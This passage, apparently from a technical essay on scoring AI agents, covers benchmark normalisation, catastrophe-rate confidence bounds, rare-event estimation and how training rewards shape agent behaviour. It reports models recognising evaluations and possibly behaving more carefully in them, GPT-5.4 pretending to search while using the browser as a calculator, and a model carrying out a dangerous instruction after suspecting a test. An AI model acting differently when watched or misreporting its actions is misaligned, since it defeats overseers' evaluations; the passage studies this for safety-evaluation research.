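Raising the penalty doesn't help. At 1,000,000 points per extinction, every score in the table would stay the same, because the penalty appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. Real problems also include other losses, so the penalty doesn't cancel completely, but it comes closer to doing so as it grows. Normalisation may therefore remove the effect of a designer's careful estimate of how bad an extinction is.

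Normalisation also limits how much any one problem can affect the total score. In 2018, each problem was worth at most one point, whether it involved an endangered species or a dice game. In the official results, SOGBOFA scored 18.3 out of 20 on the endangered-fish problems, while PROST-DD, the eventual winner, scored 5.9. PROST-DD more than made up the difference on the dice game Push Your Luck, where it scored 15.0 to SOGBOFA's 1.4. These scores don't show how often either planner lost the fish, and a zero could also mean that a planner hadn't finished its runs.

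The 2023 competition kept both ends of this scale, but the published descriptions differ on how the floor was applied. The rules applied it to the average over all 50 runs. In their later overview, Taitler and colleagues write that the organisers set "any episode's reward" below the baseline to zero, and an episode is a single run. This may just be loose wording, but the two methods can produce very different scores. Suppose the baseline is 0, the best entrant averages 100, and a planner earns 80 points in each of 49 runs and −4,000 in the other. Its average is −1.6, so it scores 0 if the floor applies to the average. If the floor applies to each run, the −4,000 counts as 0 and the planner scores 0.78.

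The organisers' stated reason doesn't require a floor in either place. They could have kept negative scores and dealt with skipped problems separately, as in 2004.

### Scores that depend on who else enters

When scores are scaled to the best entrant's result, a new entrant can change everyone else's score. Seipp (2019) objects to this in *Planner Metrics Should Satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, arguing that how two planners rank against each other should depend only on those two. This condition comes from voting theory, where it is one of the requirements in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem.

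Seipp's example uses planning problems with no randomness, where a planner's score for a problem is the lowest known cost divided by the cost of its own plan. Before the competition, the organisers know of a plan with cost 2 for the first problem and one with cost 6 for the second.

| | Planner A | Planner B | Planner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost on problem 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cost on problem 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
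| **Total score without C** | **1.40** | **1.30** | |
| **Total score with C** | **0.65** | **0.70** | **1.40** |

Without C, the lowest known costs are 2 and 4, and A wins. If C then finds a plan of cost 1 for the second problem, A's lead over B there shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05, while B's lead of 0.1 on the first problem stays the same. B now ranks above A, although neither planner has changed.

The recalculated 2014 scores contain a small real example. G-Pack's score rises from 0.734 to 0.739 when PROST stops after 30 runs, even though G-Pack's own results are the same in both columns. PROST's lucky streaks had raised the top of the scale, which lowered G-Pack's score.

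The same mechanism can weaken a penalty. If a catastrophe lowers a planner's average reward by 50 points on a scale from 0 to 100, its normalised score falls by half a point. If a new entrant then earns 200, perhaps through a lucky gamble, the scale extends to 200 and the same catastrophe lowers the score by only a quarter of a point.

Seipp warns that a team could also exploit such dependence deliberately, by submitting imitations of a strong rival to lower the rival's score. A 2019 contest called the Sparkle Planning Challenge judged each planner by how much worse a portfolio of all the entrants would do without it. In Seipp's example, planner A solves one task out of 100 and planner B solves the other 99, so B wins. If somebody submits a near copy of B, removing either one barely hurts the portfolio, and A wins instead.

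Testers could instead rank the planners on each problem and combine the rankings like votes in an election. Geißer and colleagues consider this but point out that no voting system satisfies every reasonable criterion. Rankings also discard success rates, which matter most here. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that if testers record only which of two options did better, they can't distinguish success rates of 90% and 80% from rates of 20% and 10%. The proof swaps successes and failures, which leaves the pattern of winners unchanged because an option that succeeds more often also fails less often.

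Their experiment shows how misleading this can be. They took 12 tasks that an agent had already failed and let language models retry, check the result or hand over to another agent. For one model, two independent rounds of attempts agreed on the best option in 85.4% of comparisons, but in every one of those comparisons all three options had failed in both rounds and tied for first place. The chosen option succeeded 1.4% of the time.

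The proof also applies to catastrophes. Two agents that destroy the backups in 10% and 20% of their runs produce the same pattern of winners as two that destroy them in 80% and 90%, so a ranking can show which agent is safer but not whether either one is safe.

Seipp proposes scoring against a fixed reference. Taitler and colleagues report that the 2023 track for planning without chance did this, using reference plans that didn't depend on the participants for all but a very few problems. The probabilistic track still used the best result as its reference. That result came from one of the organisers' baseline planners, which anyone can run again, on 22 of the track's 40 problems.

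*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* scores agents relative to two fixed points. A submission that does nothing scores 0, and the threshold for a gold medal in the original human competition scores 100. An agent that beats the threshold can score more than 100. Fixed points like these can be set without knowing the optimum, and later entrants can't move them. For agents that can do damage, scores should also be able to go below 0.

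### Which average, and what it leaves out

Even when each task is scored sensibly, the ranking of systems can depend on how the scores are averaged. In *Benchmarks Old and New*, Moraru and Edelkamp (2019) compared five planners on 69 families of problems. Scorpion solved the most problems, 1,208 against 1,164 for Complementary2, but some families contained many more problems than others. When they gave each family equal weight, Complementary2 came out ahead, 62.1% to 60.1%.

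Whether a benchmark averages over tasks or over categories affects how much hazardous tasks count. If 15 of a benchmark's 750 tasks are hazardous, they make up 2% of an average over tasks. If they form one of ten equally weighted categories, they make up 10% of the score. A designer can weight categories equally to give rare hazards more influence, but should say so.

Other averages leave some results out altogether. In 2021, researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, proposed the interquartile mean as a better summary of a few runs on many tasks. It pools the normalised scores of all runs, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the middle half:

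$$\mathrm{IQM} = 2\int_{0.25}^{0.75} F^{-1}(u)\,du$$

Here $F^{-1}(u)$ means the same as in the formula for CVaR. CVaR averages the worst runs, whereas the interquartile mean discards them before averaging.

The interquartile mean suits its original purpose of measuring typical performance. It is steadier than a plain average, which can depend heavily on one game in which a program happened to score thousands of points. But when an agent can cause catastrophes, the worst runs matter most, and the interquartile mean discards them.

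To test this, let a success again be worth 1, a harmless failure 0 and a catastrophe −100.

| Agent | Success | Harmless failure | Catastrophe | Plain average | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Bold | 90% | 8% | 2% | −1.10 | 1.00 |
| Slow but harmless | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Wrecker | 76% | 0% | 24% | −23.24 | 1.00 |
| Slightly worse wrecker | 74% | 0% | 26% | −25.26 | −1.02 |

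The wrecker causes a catastrophe in almost a quarter of its runs, yet it still ties for first place, ahead of an agent that never harms anything. The interquartile mean discards the lowest 25% of scores, so catastrophes in fewer than 25% of runs don't count, however large the penalty. Two more catastrophes per 100 runs would drop the wrecker from first place to last.

Trimming can still remove catastrophic failures when each task's runs are averaged first. If a fifth of the tasks are hazardous and the agent destroys something in all of them, those tasks make up most of the lowest-scoring quarter, which is discarded. A median is worse, since anything that happens in fewer than half of the runs may not affect it.

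A designer who worries about freak high scores can limit only those, for example by capping each task's score at a fixed maximum, and leave low scores unchanged. The average will then vary more from one test to the next than if low scores were also limited, because a single catastrophe can lower it a lot.

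## Estimating a catastrophe rate from a limited number of runs

A scoring rule can penalise only the catastrophes that happen during the test. The hypothetical agent Careful causes a catastrophe in 0.1% of its runs, so it will usually complete a 100-run test without one and have a measured catastrophe rate of 0%. The fewer runs a test has, the higher the true rate can be when the measured rate is 0%.

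### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent causes a catastrophe in each run with probability $c$, independently of its other runs. The chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-c)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-c)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. The bound is 9.5% after 30 runs without a catastrophe, the number of runs per problem in the early planning competitions. It falls to 3.9% after 75 such runs, the number used in 2018, and to 0.1% after 3,000.

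If the true rate is above the bound, a test of $n$ runs has less than a 5% chance of producing no catastrophes. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If the test produces one or two catastrophes, the bound is the rate at which that many or fewer would occur 5% of the time. It is about 4.7/$n$ after one catastrophe and 6.3/$n$ after two, so one catastrophe in 3,000 runs raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

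If each run has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 1,000 independent runs is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. Ruling out a rate that high with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean test runs, meaning runs without a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that the chance of any catastrophe in use is at most 5%, a company needs $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.95$, or about 58.4, clean test runs for every run in use. For 10,000 tasks a year, that is about 584,000 test runs. If the company can accept an average of one catastrophe a year, about 30,000 clean test runs are enough for the same confidence.

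Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for whom one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. They say the carmaker would have to drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its car is safe enough. But a car that averages one accident per 100 million miles would still complete that distance without an accident 37% of the time, so 95% confidence would take 300 million accident-free miles.

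### Telling two agents apart

Comparing two agents takes more runs than checking that one is below a limit. To tell catastrophe rates $c_1$ and $c_2$ apart, each agent needs about

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{c_1(1-c_1) + c_2(1-c_2)}{(c_1 - c_2)^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the answer is about 4,700 runs per agent. For 0.1% and 0.05% it is about 47,000.

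If two agents have true catastrophe rates of 1% and 0.5% and each is run 100 times, the more dangerous agent causes more catastrophes only 47% of the time. They tie 35% of the time, and the more dangerous agent looks safer the other 18% of the time. Rankings by catastrophe rate after 100 runs therefore depend largely on luck, and a leaderboard that uses them should at least show the upper confidence bound beside each rate.

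### Repeated runs of the same task

These calculations assume independent runs. A benchmark could reach 3,000 runs by repeating 30 tasks 100 times each. If none of the runs ends in catastrophe, the 0.1% bound holds for those 30 tasks. But if the agent always causes a catastrophe on certain kinds of task and never on others, the 99 repeats of each task add no information. The test then has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound on the share of dangerous tasks is 9.5%.

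Most cases are somewhere in between. With $m$ runs per task and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same task, $n$ runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 reduces the 3,000 runs to about 275 and raises the bound to about 1.1%.

Different tasks can also be near copies of each other. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, office tasks built from the same template differ only in names, contents and wording. An agent that misunderstands one version will probably misunderstand the others, so the analysis treats the 47 templates as the independent units. It draws 47 templates at random with replacement, keeps every run from each one, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

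On clear tasks, 4.1% of the 1,477 successful runs included an unauthorised change. Treating these runs as independent gives an interval of about 3% to 5%, while resampling whole templates gives 2.2% to 6.4%. The second interval is about twice as wide, so the runs estimate the rate only about as precisely as 340 independent runs would.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because the same templates can be drawn for both, so a difficult template counts against each. The gap between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 is 16.4 percentage points, with an interval of 8.9 to 24.8 points. But each task was attempted only once, so none of these intervals accounts for variation between runs of the same task.

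Resampling fails when the runs contain no catastrophes, because every resample also contains none and the interval is 0% to 0%. A cautious alternative is to put the number of templates into the formula for clean runs. For 47 clean templates, the upper bound is 6.2%.

### Making catastrophes more common on purpose

The simplest way to learn about rare catastrophes is to test the agent on tasks where they can happen. If 5% of ordinary tasks are hazardous and the rest can't cause a catastrophe, 3,000 runs without a catastrophe on a varied sample of hazardous tasks give an upper bound on the catastrophe rate of 0.1% for those tasks and 0.005% overall. The overall bound depends on the 5% figure being accurate and the other tasks being harmless.

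Importance sampling takes this further. Testers run an altered agent that causes catastrophes more often, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if run $x_i$ ends in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the original and altered agents would produce that run. If the original agent causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 runs and the altered agent does so in half of its runs, each catastrophe counts as 1/5,000 on average. The estimate is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000, and it is based on many observed catastrophes.

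*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to harmful answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To avoid so much sampling, the researchers made refusals less likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. Their estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

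Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. Measuring a one-in-a-billion event to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion runs. They instead trained the model to make the event more likely, with a penalty that kept the altered model close to the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each, 95% of them were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, averaged over these events.

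The events in that 800-fold result were also simple, such as whether a particular word fragment appears in a short text. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities separately. The models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, are tiny by current standards. Long agent runs would be harder because the ratio $p/q$ multiplies over every token, so small differences between the two models build up.

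The most serious problem arises when the altered agent rarely causes one kind of catastrophe. Suppose it often wipes backups but almost never emails customer data to strangers, while the original agent does both about equally often. The sample will probably contain only wiped backups, so the estimate will be about half the true rate, and the error won't be detectable from the data. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2015), in *Estimating Rewards & Rare Events in Nondeterministic Systems*, applied importance sampling to Markov decision processes and warn that the standard confidence bounds don't apply to its estimates. A benchmark shouldn't present such an estimate as if it were as reliable as a bound from clean runs.

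### Splitting promising runs

Importance splitting leaves the agent unchanged and makes more attempts from runs that seem to be heading for a catastrophe. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers at once with equal weights. At intervals they pause, group the unfinished answers by signs of where they are heading, and continue about the same number from each group, copying answers in small groups and dropping some from large ones. The answers that continue share their group's total weight, so the estimate is right on average even if the grouping is poor.

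Poor grouping makes the method inefficient. In the main test, a small story-writing model produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. The best grouping needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling. Grouping by a toxicity score alone needed 2.6 times as many, and random grouping more than five times as many. Even with the best grouping, the estimates varied over 40 repeats by more than the probability they were meant to measure. The method does let testers reuse the samples if they later change the definition of harm.

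*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to prompts. The method raises the threshold for bad behaviour in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing each stage. With four stages and a one-in-ten chance of passing each, the final probability is 1 in 10,000. The paper uses as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4, produce extremely long answers.

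Splitting uses stages, which can be defined for overlong answers by how far they exceed the acceptable length. A database deletion has no such degrees, so testers would need some other sign that an agent's run is getting closer to one, such as the agent acquiring the permissions for it. They would also have to copy the whole environment partway through a run, including its files and mailboxes.

### Searching for failures

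In 2018, Uesato and colleagues combined adversarial search with importance sampling. They tested programs that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid on its feet. To find dangerous starting conditions, they trained a predictor on failures from earlier stages of each program's training, when the program failed more often. The search repeatedly drew a batch of starting conditions and ran the program from the one with the highest predicted risk.

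| | Random testing | With the predictor | Fewer episodes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The top two rows give medians over five programs. In the bottom two rows, an estimate counts as good enough if it is within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

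The predictor is far more useful for finding a failure than for estimating the failure rate, because an estimate has to cover all the important ways of failing, while a search needs to find only one. It also relies on the finished program failing in similar ways to its weaker predecessors. That is plausible for a humanoid that falls over, but less so for a language model that has learned skills its earlier versions lacked.

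Random testing was particularly bad at choosing between programs. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid program, 36 never failed in random tests, so the tests couldn't rank those 36. Using the predictor, they picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

### Extrapolating from the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that haven't happened yet. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. For the riskiest queries, extreme value theory suggests a straight line:

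$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b$$

Here $\psi(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. The method fits a line with parameters $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test, then extends it to a larger $n$.

Forecasts about misuse that used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. Such forecasts are useful for deciding whether to worry, but hardly precise enough to certify that an agent's catastrophe rate is below a limit.

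The method assumes that queries in use resemble those in the test. It also relies on only ten data points. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and in most of their misuse tests they measured the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence, because sampling whole answers took too much computation. Estimates from Angell and colleagues can replace that measurement. Angell and colleagues estimated risks for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests and used them to predict the worst-case risk on the other 70% fairly accurately.

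Applying the method to agents would require a catastrophe probability for each task. If no task ever produces a catastrophe, there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Ordinary use and deliberate search

Uesato and colleagues' search made the humanoid fall in about 3% of attempts, about 3,000 times the rate under random starting conditions. A failure rate from a search depends on the searcher's skill and persistence as well as on the agent. Testers can convert it into a rate for ordinary use only if they know how often each case they searched would normally come up. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also distinguishes finding a failure from estimating its probability.

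The opposite mistake is to report a low rate from ordinary prompts as evidence that an agent will withstand an attacker. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways without trying to trick the target. For one request, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. Someone who keeps rewording a request may therefore get a harmful answer quite quickly, even if the original wording almost never produces one.

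A rate measured on artificial prompts doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues generate their prompts mathematically from another model's vocabulary, and they say their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how common the behaviour is in deployment.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use by having it write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations in all, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates seen after release. When a type of misbehaviour became noticeably more or less common, the forecasts had the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for tests built from prompts that had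 caused trouble before. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as forecast.

This is the right sort of evidence for ordinary use, but it provides little information about very rare outcomes. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). Agents are also harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services outside the conversation, which the simulation has to imitate.

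A benchmark should therefore list the source of the tasks beside every catastrophe rate. If the tasks came from a search, it should also list the number of attempts and what the searchers were allowed to do.

### When the agent recognises the test

All of these estimates assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would in use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read records of its own runs and decide whether each came from a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can recognise tests when asked, but not that it notices them unprompted or changes its behaviour.

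The evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes overall. However, when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, 24% of its runs on hazardous tasks were unsafe, compared with 39% of its other runs on such tasks. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the most obviously dangerous tasks might both look like tests and be easier to refuse. In one run, the model suspected a test, considered that refusing might be the correct answer, and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

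The bias could also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it realises its actions have no consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study which found that models' behaviour changed little when they said they were being tested. The same paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

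Some developers now check before release whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam said it was in a test during safety evaluations and during real use. The rates were similar except in the jailbreak evaluation, which uses prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The report treats a high rate as a warning that behaviour in the test may not match behaviour in use, but cautions that a low rate can't rule this out, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

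More runs of the same test don't correct for an agent that is more careful when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent gets through 3,000 runs without a catastrophe but recognises 90% of them as tests and is more careful in those. Only the other 300 show how it behaves when it thinks the task is real, so the upper bound on its catastrophe rate in that situation is 1% instead of 0.1%. Unless the agent says when it suspects a test, nobody can tell which 300 they are.

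## What agents learn when the score is the training reward

We can use a break-even penalty to work out which of two policies scores higher, but not which one an agent will follow after training on that score. To learn the higher-scoring policy, the agent has to try it, receive a different reward for it than for the other policy, and apply what it learned in new situations, and training can fail at any of these steps.

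Most experiments on the subject use factual questions, short programming tasks or simulated robots. These experiments are good evidence that rewards shape behaviour but much weaker evidence about rare disasters.

### How a reward changes behaviour

GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, has the model make a group of attempts at the same task. It then gives each attempt an "advantage", which compares its reward $r_i$ with those of the rest of the group:

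$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

Training can also change behaviour that the reward ignores. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how a trait spreads under natural selection. For a trait that is visible in the model's output, the change in its average level $T$ after one training step is

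$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if a run shows the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and $\omega$ is the factor by which a training step multiplies that run's probability. Suppose 1% of runs end with wiped backups, and the step makes those runs 10% more likely on average. The catastrophe rate then rises to 1.1%, even if the reward has nothing to do with backups.

Rewarding only success can therefore make an agent safer or more dangerous, depending on whether catastrophes are more common in its failed runs or its successful ones. Agent B, one of the two invented agents that tidied up customer records, destroyed the backups in 2 of its 90 successful runs and 4 of its 10 failed runs. If training raises its success rate to 95% and the catastrophe rate within each group stays the same, its overall catastrophe rate falls from 6% to about 4%. But if wiping the backups freed the disk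 space it needed to finish, catastrophes would be more common in successful runs, and the same reward would make them more frequent.

A developer can check for this before training by comparing the success rates of damaging and harmless runs. The runs have to be attempts at the same task, because those are what GRPO compares. In SABench, the set of office tasks, unauthorised changes were far more common in failed runs than in successful ones. This may not mean that damaging runs succeed less often than harmless runs at the same task, because the figures pool many tasks and a confusing task could cause both the failure and the damage.

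Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. They kept the reward fixed and varied how common an irrelevant trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good answers. The trait spread when it accompanied good answers and declined when it accompanied bad ones. They then trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for being correct. The equation closely accounted for changes in how often a wrong suggestion swayed the model. However, $\omega$ can be calculated only after the training step, so the equation can explain a change afterward but can't forecast it.

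### Catastrophes that never come up in training

Each training run by Soubki and colleagues had 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight answers per question, or 12,800 attempts in all. An outcome that occurs once in 100,000 attempts has an 88% chance of never appearing in a run of that size. If it never appears, a penalty for it has no effect, however large.

The probability of the catastrophe can still change during training, because the weights that produce it also produce the agent's ordinary behaviour, and training keeps changing those weights. An agent that learns to skip confirmation steps on harmless tasks may well skip them before a deletion too, and the training data would contain no sign of the problem.

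A catastrophe that the scorer ignores is a worse problem than one that is merely rare, because more training doesn't teach the agent to avoid it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) considers a sandbox whose automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Such a scorer rewards the agent for completing the task even when a person would have wanted it to stop.

Even when a catastrophe occurs during training, GRPO's formula can remove most of the difference between a heavy penalty and a light one. For example, a group of eight attempts might have five successes worth 1 each, two harmless failures worth 0 and one catastrophe. The table shows the advantage of each kind of attempt.

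| Penalty for the catastrophe | Success | Harmless failure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.18 | −2.63 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −2.65 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 makes the catastrophe's advantage only a quarter more negative. In a group of eight, that advantage can never go below $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, because a larger penalty also raises the standard deviation that the formula divides by. The larger penalty also makes the advantages of a success and a harmless failure almost equal, so this group hardly encourages the agent to finish the task. Normalising the planning competition's scores had a similar effect on the extinction penalty.

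Groups without a catastrophe are unaffected, so the agent can still learn to succeed from them. But if a designer decides that a wiped backup is as bad as 100 unfinished tasks, training may not preserve that ratio. Developers can leave out the division by the standard deviation, though this makes updates very large whenever a catastrophe occurs. They can also penalize catastrophes separately from the task reward.

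### Changing the reward and keeping the task

The clearest experiments train the same model on the same questions with two different rewards. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a right-or-wrong reward with a three-way one. Both give +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For "I don't know", the right-or-wrong reward gives −1 and the three-way reward gives 0.

If one attempt in a group declines to answer and the others are all wrong, the right-or-wrong reward gives every attempt −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-way reward, declining has a positive advantage whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. This has the same effect as the 50% confidence threshold, although the model is never told about a threshold.

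Wei and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them on four sets of factual questions, with and without documents to consult. The figures below are averages over the four sets, and the last column is calculated from them using the break-even formula.

| Model | Correct: right-or-wrong reward | Correct: three-way reward | Wrong: right-or-wrong reward | Wrong: three-way reward | Break-even penalty |
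|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | 28.6% | 18.6% | 70.6% | 12.9% | 0.17 |
| Llama, from memory | 36.7% | 31.0% | 63.3% | 20.5% | 0.13 |
| Qwen, with documents | 47.9% | 37.6% | 50.1% | 14.6% | 0.29 |
| Llama, with documents | 52.2% | 44.4% | 47.7% | 18.8% | 0.27 |

The three-way reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points and cut mistakes by more than half. It is the better choice if a wrong answer does at least a third as much harm as a right answer does good.

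Compared with the untrained model, the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy in all four settings, but it also raised the share of wrong answers in three of them. For Qwen answering from memory, that share rose from 61.4% to 70.6%. Accuracy and the share of wrong answers could both rise because the models almost stopped saying "I don't know". This is very direct evidence that training can teach a model to avoid the better of two outcomes when the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

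Rewarding caution also worked more reliably than showing the model examples of it. For the examples, the researchers used R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if all of them were wrong, and trained the model to imitate the labels. When Qwen answered from memory, it then declined most questions, getting only 9.8% right and 11.3% wrong. Llama with documents hardly became more cautious and still got 48.8% wrong.

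Another option is to have the model state how confident it is and reward it for being accurate about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. A correct answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

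It might seem that a model could do well by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. That earns exactly 0, though. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is $p$ itself, and the expected reward is then

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

With the squared error as the penalty, the expected reward for an honest answer is never negative and rises with $p$, the chance that the answer is right. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting that chance honestly. The logarithmic score, another common measure of confidence, lacks this property because its penalty has no limit. Under that score, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so a well-trained model would be pushed towards answering wrongly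 on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They measured calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
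| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second reward lowered accuracy on the trained task by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. Training for correctness alone improved calibration on the trained task but made it worse on six others (last column). Testing only the trained task would have missed this harm.

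The new reward reduced the calibration error on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10. A version first trained on written-out confidence analyses was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other kinds of questions dropped significantly.

Like the benchmarks that penalise guessing, these experiments don't show that an agent would become more careful with somebody's files. A well-calibrated agent might report 60% confidence that it had found the right folder and delete the folder anyway. The stated confidence helps only if the agent's policy, or a program that checks its actions, uses it to decide when to stop.

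### Training under a cost limit

A cap on the catastrophe rate works as a rule for ranking agents, but it isn't directly usable as a reward, because no single run has a catastrophe rate. The usual solution is to turn the cap into a penalty and let the training process find its size. For a success rate $S$, a catastrophe rate $c$ and a limit $\kappa$, the Lagrange-multiplier method combines the two aims in one expression:

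$$L = S - \lambda\,(c - \kappa)$$

The agent tries to make $L$ as large as possible, while the penalty $\lambda$, called the multiplier, goes up whenever the agent exceeds the limit. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Start with a small multiplier, often zero.
2. Train the agent for a while, with $\lambda$ subtracted from the reward for each catastrophe.
3. Measure the catastrophe rate in the latest runs.
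4. Replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda + \eta\,(c - \kappa)$, or with zero if that is negative, and go back to step 2. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier moves.

Suppose a learner can settle on the policy of either Bold or Careful, the two invented working agents, and always finds the one with the higher score. Bold has a success rate of 90% and a catastrophe rate of 2%, while Careful has 80% and 0.1%. The limit is 0.5% and the step size is 100.

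| Round | Multiplier | Policy learned | Catastrophe rate | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Bold | 2% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | Bold | 2% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | Bold | 2% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 | Bold | 2% | 6.0 |
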